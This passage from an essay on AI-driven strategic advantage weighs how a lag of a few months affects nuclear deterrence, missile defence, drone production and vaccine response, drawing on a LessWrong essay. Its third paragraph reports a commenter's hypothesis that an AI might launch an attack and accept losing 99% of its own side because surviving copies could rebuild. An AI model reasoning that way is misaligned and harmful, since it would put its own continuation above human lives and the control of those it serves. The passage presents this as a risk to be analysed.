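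A project this large would also take years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, was three years. A rival could use that time to build more warheads or sabotage the shield. It could also prepare to deliver weapons by torpedo or by smuggling them in, which interceptors in space would not stop.

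The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, and that only a state with its own AI can use that time well. China could keep improving its forces as American technology improved. Russia has a larger arsenal but hardly any advanced AI, so the essay predicts that its economy and army will become obsolete, leaving it with only its nuclear weapons. Smaller nuclear powers are in an even weaker position. If this is right, a state's deterrent weakens little when it lags by a few months, but eventually weakens if the state can never keep up.

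All of this assumes an attacker that cares about its cities. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because surviving copies could rebuild. Such an AI would not need near-certainty, so it might attack with a smaller lead than any government would want. It would still have to keep enough power stations and factories working to run those copies.

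### Where a few months matter most

The lag probably matters most for vaccines and treatments, less for conventional weapons, and least for nuclear forces.

| Case | What the leader has to build | What the defender has to prepare | Effect of a lag of a few months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and treatments | Relatively little | A new medicine, in about 100 days at best | Could double the response time |
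| Robots and drones | Factories, over months or years | Factories of its own, usually with warning | At first, 1.3 to 1.4 times the production |
| Nuclear forces | Sensors and interceptors, over years | Decoys and other cheap improvements | Very little while the weapons stay hidden |

Biology ranks first because an outbreak grows while the defender waits for a vaccine, and that wait is short enough that four more months would make a large difference. Filters and lamps would rank near the bottom if the table listed them separately, because their protection depends mainly on whether anyone has installed them. Conventional weapons could rank higher late in an industrial explosion, when production doubles every few weeks, or if small differences in planning turn out to decide battles.

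The placement of nuclear forces is the least certain. If the leader secretly learned to find all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, the rival would not know it needed new decoys, and even a lead of a few weeks might be long enough to exploit.
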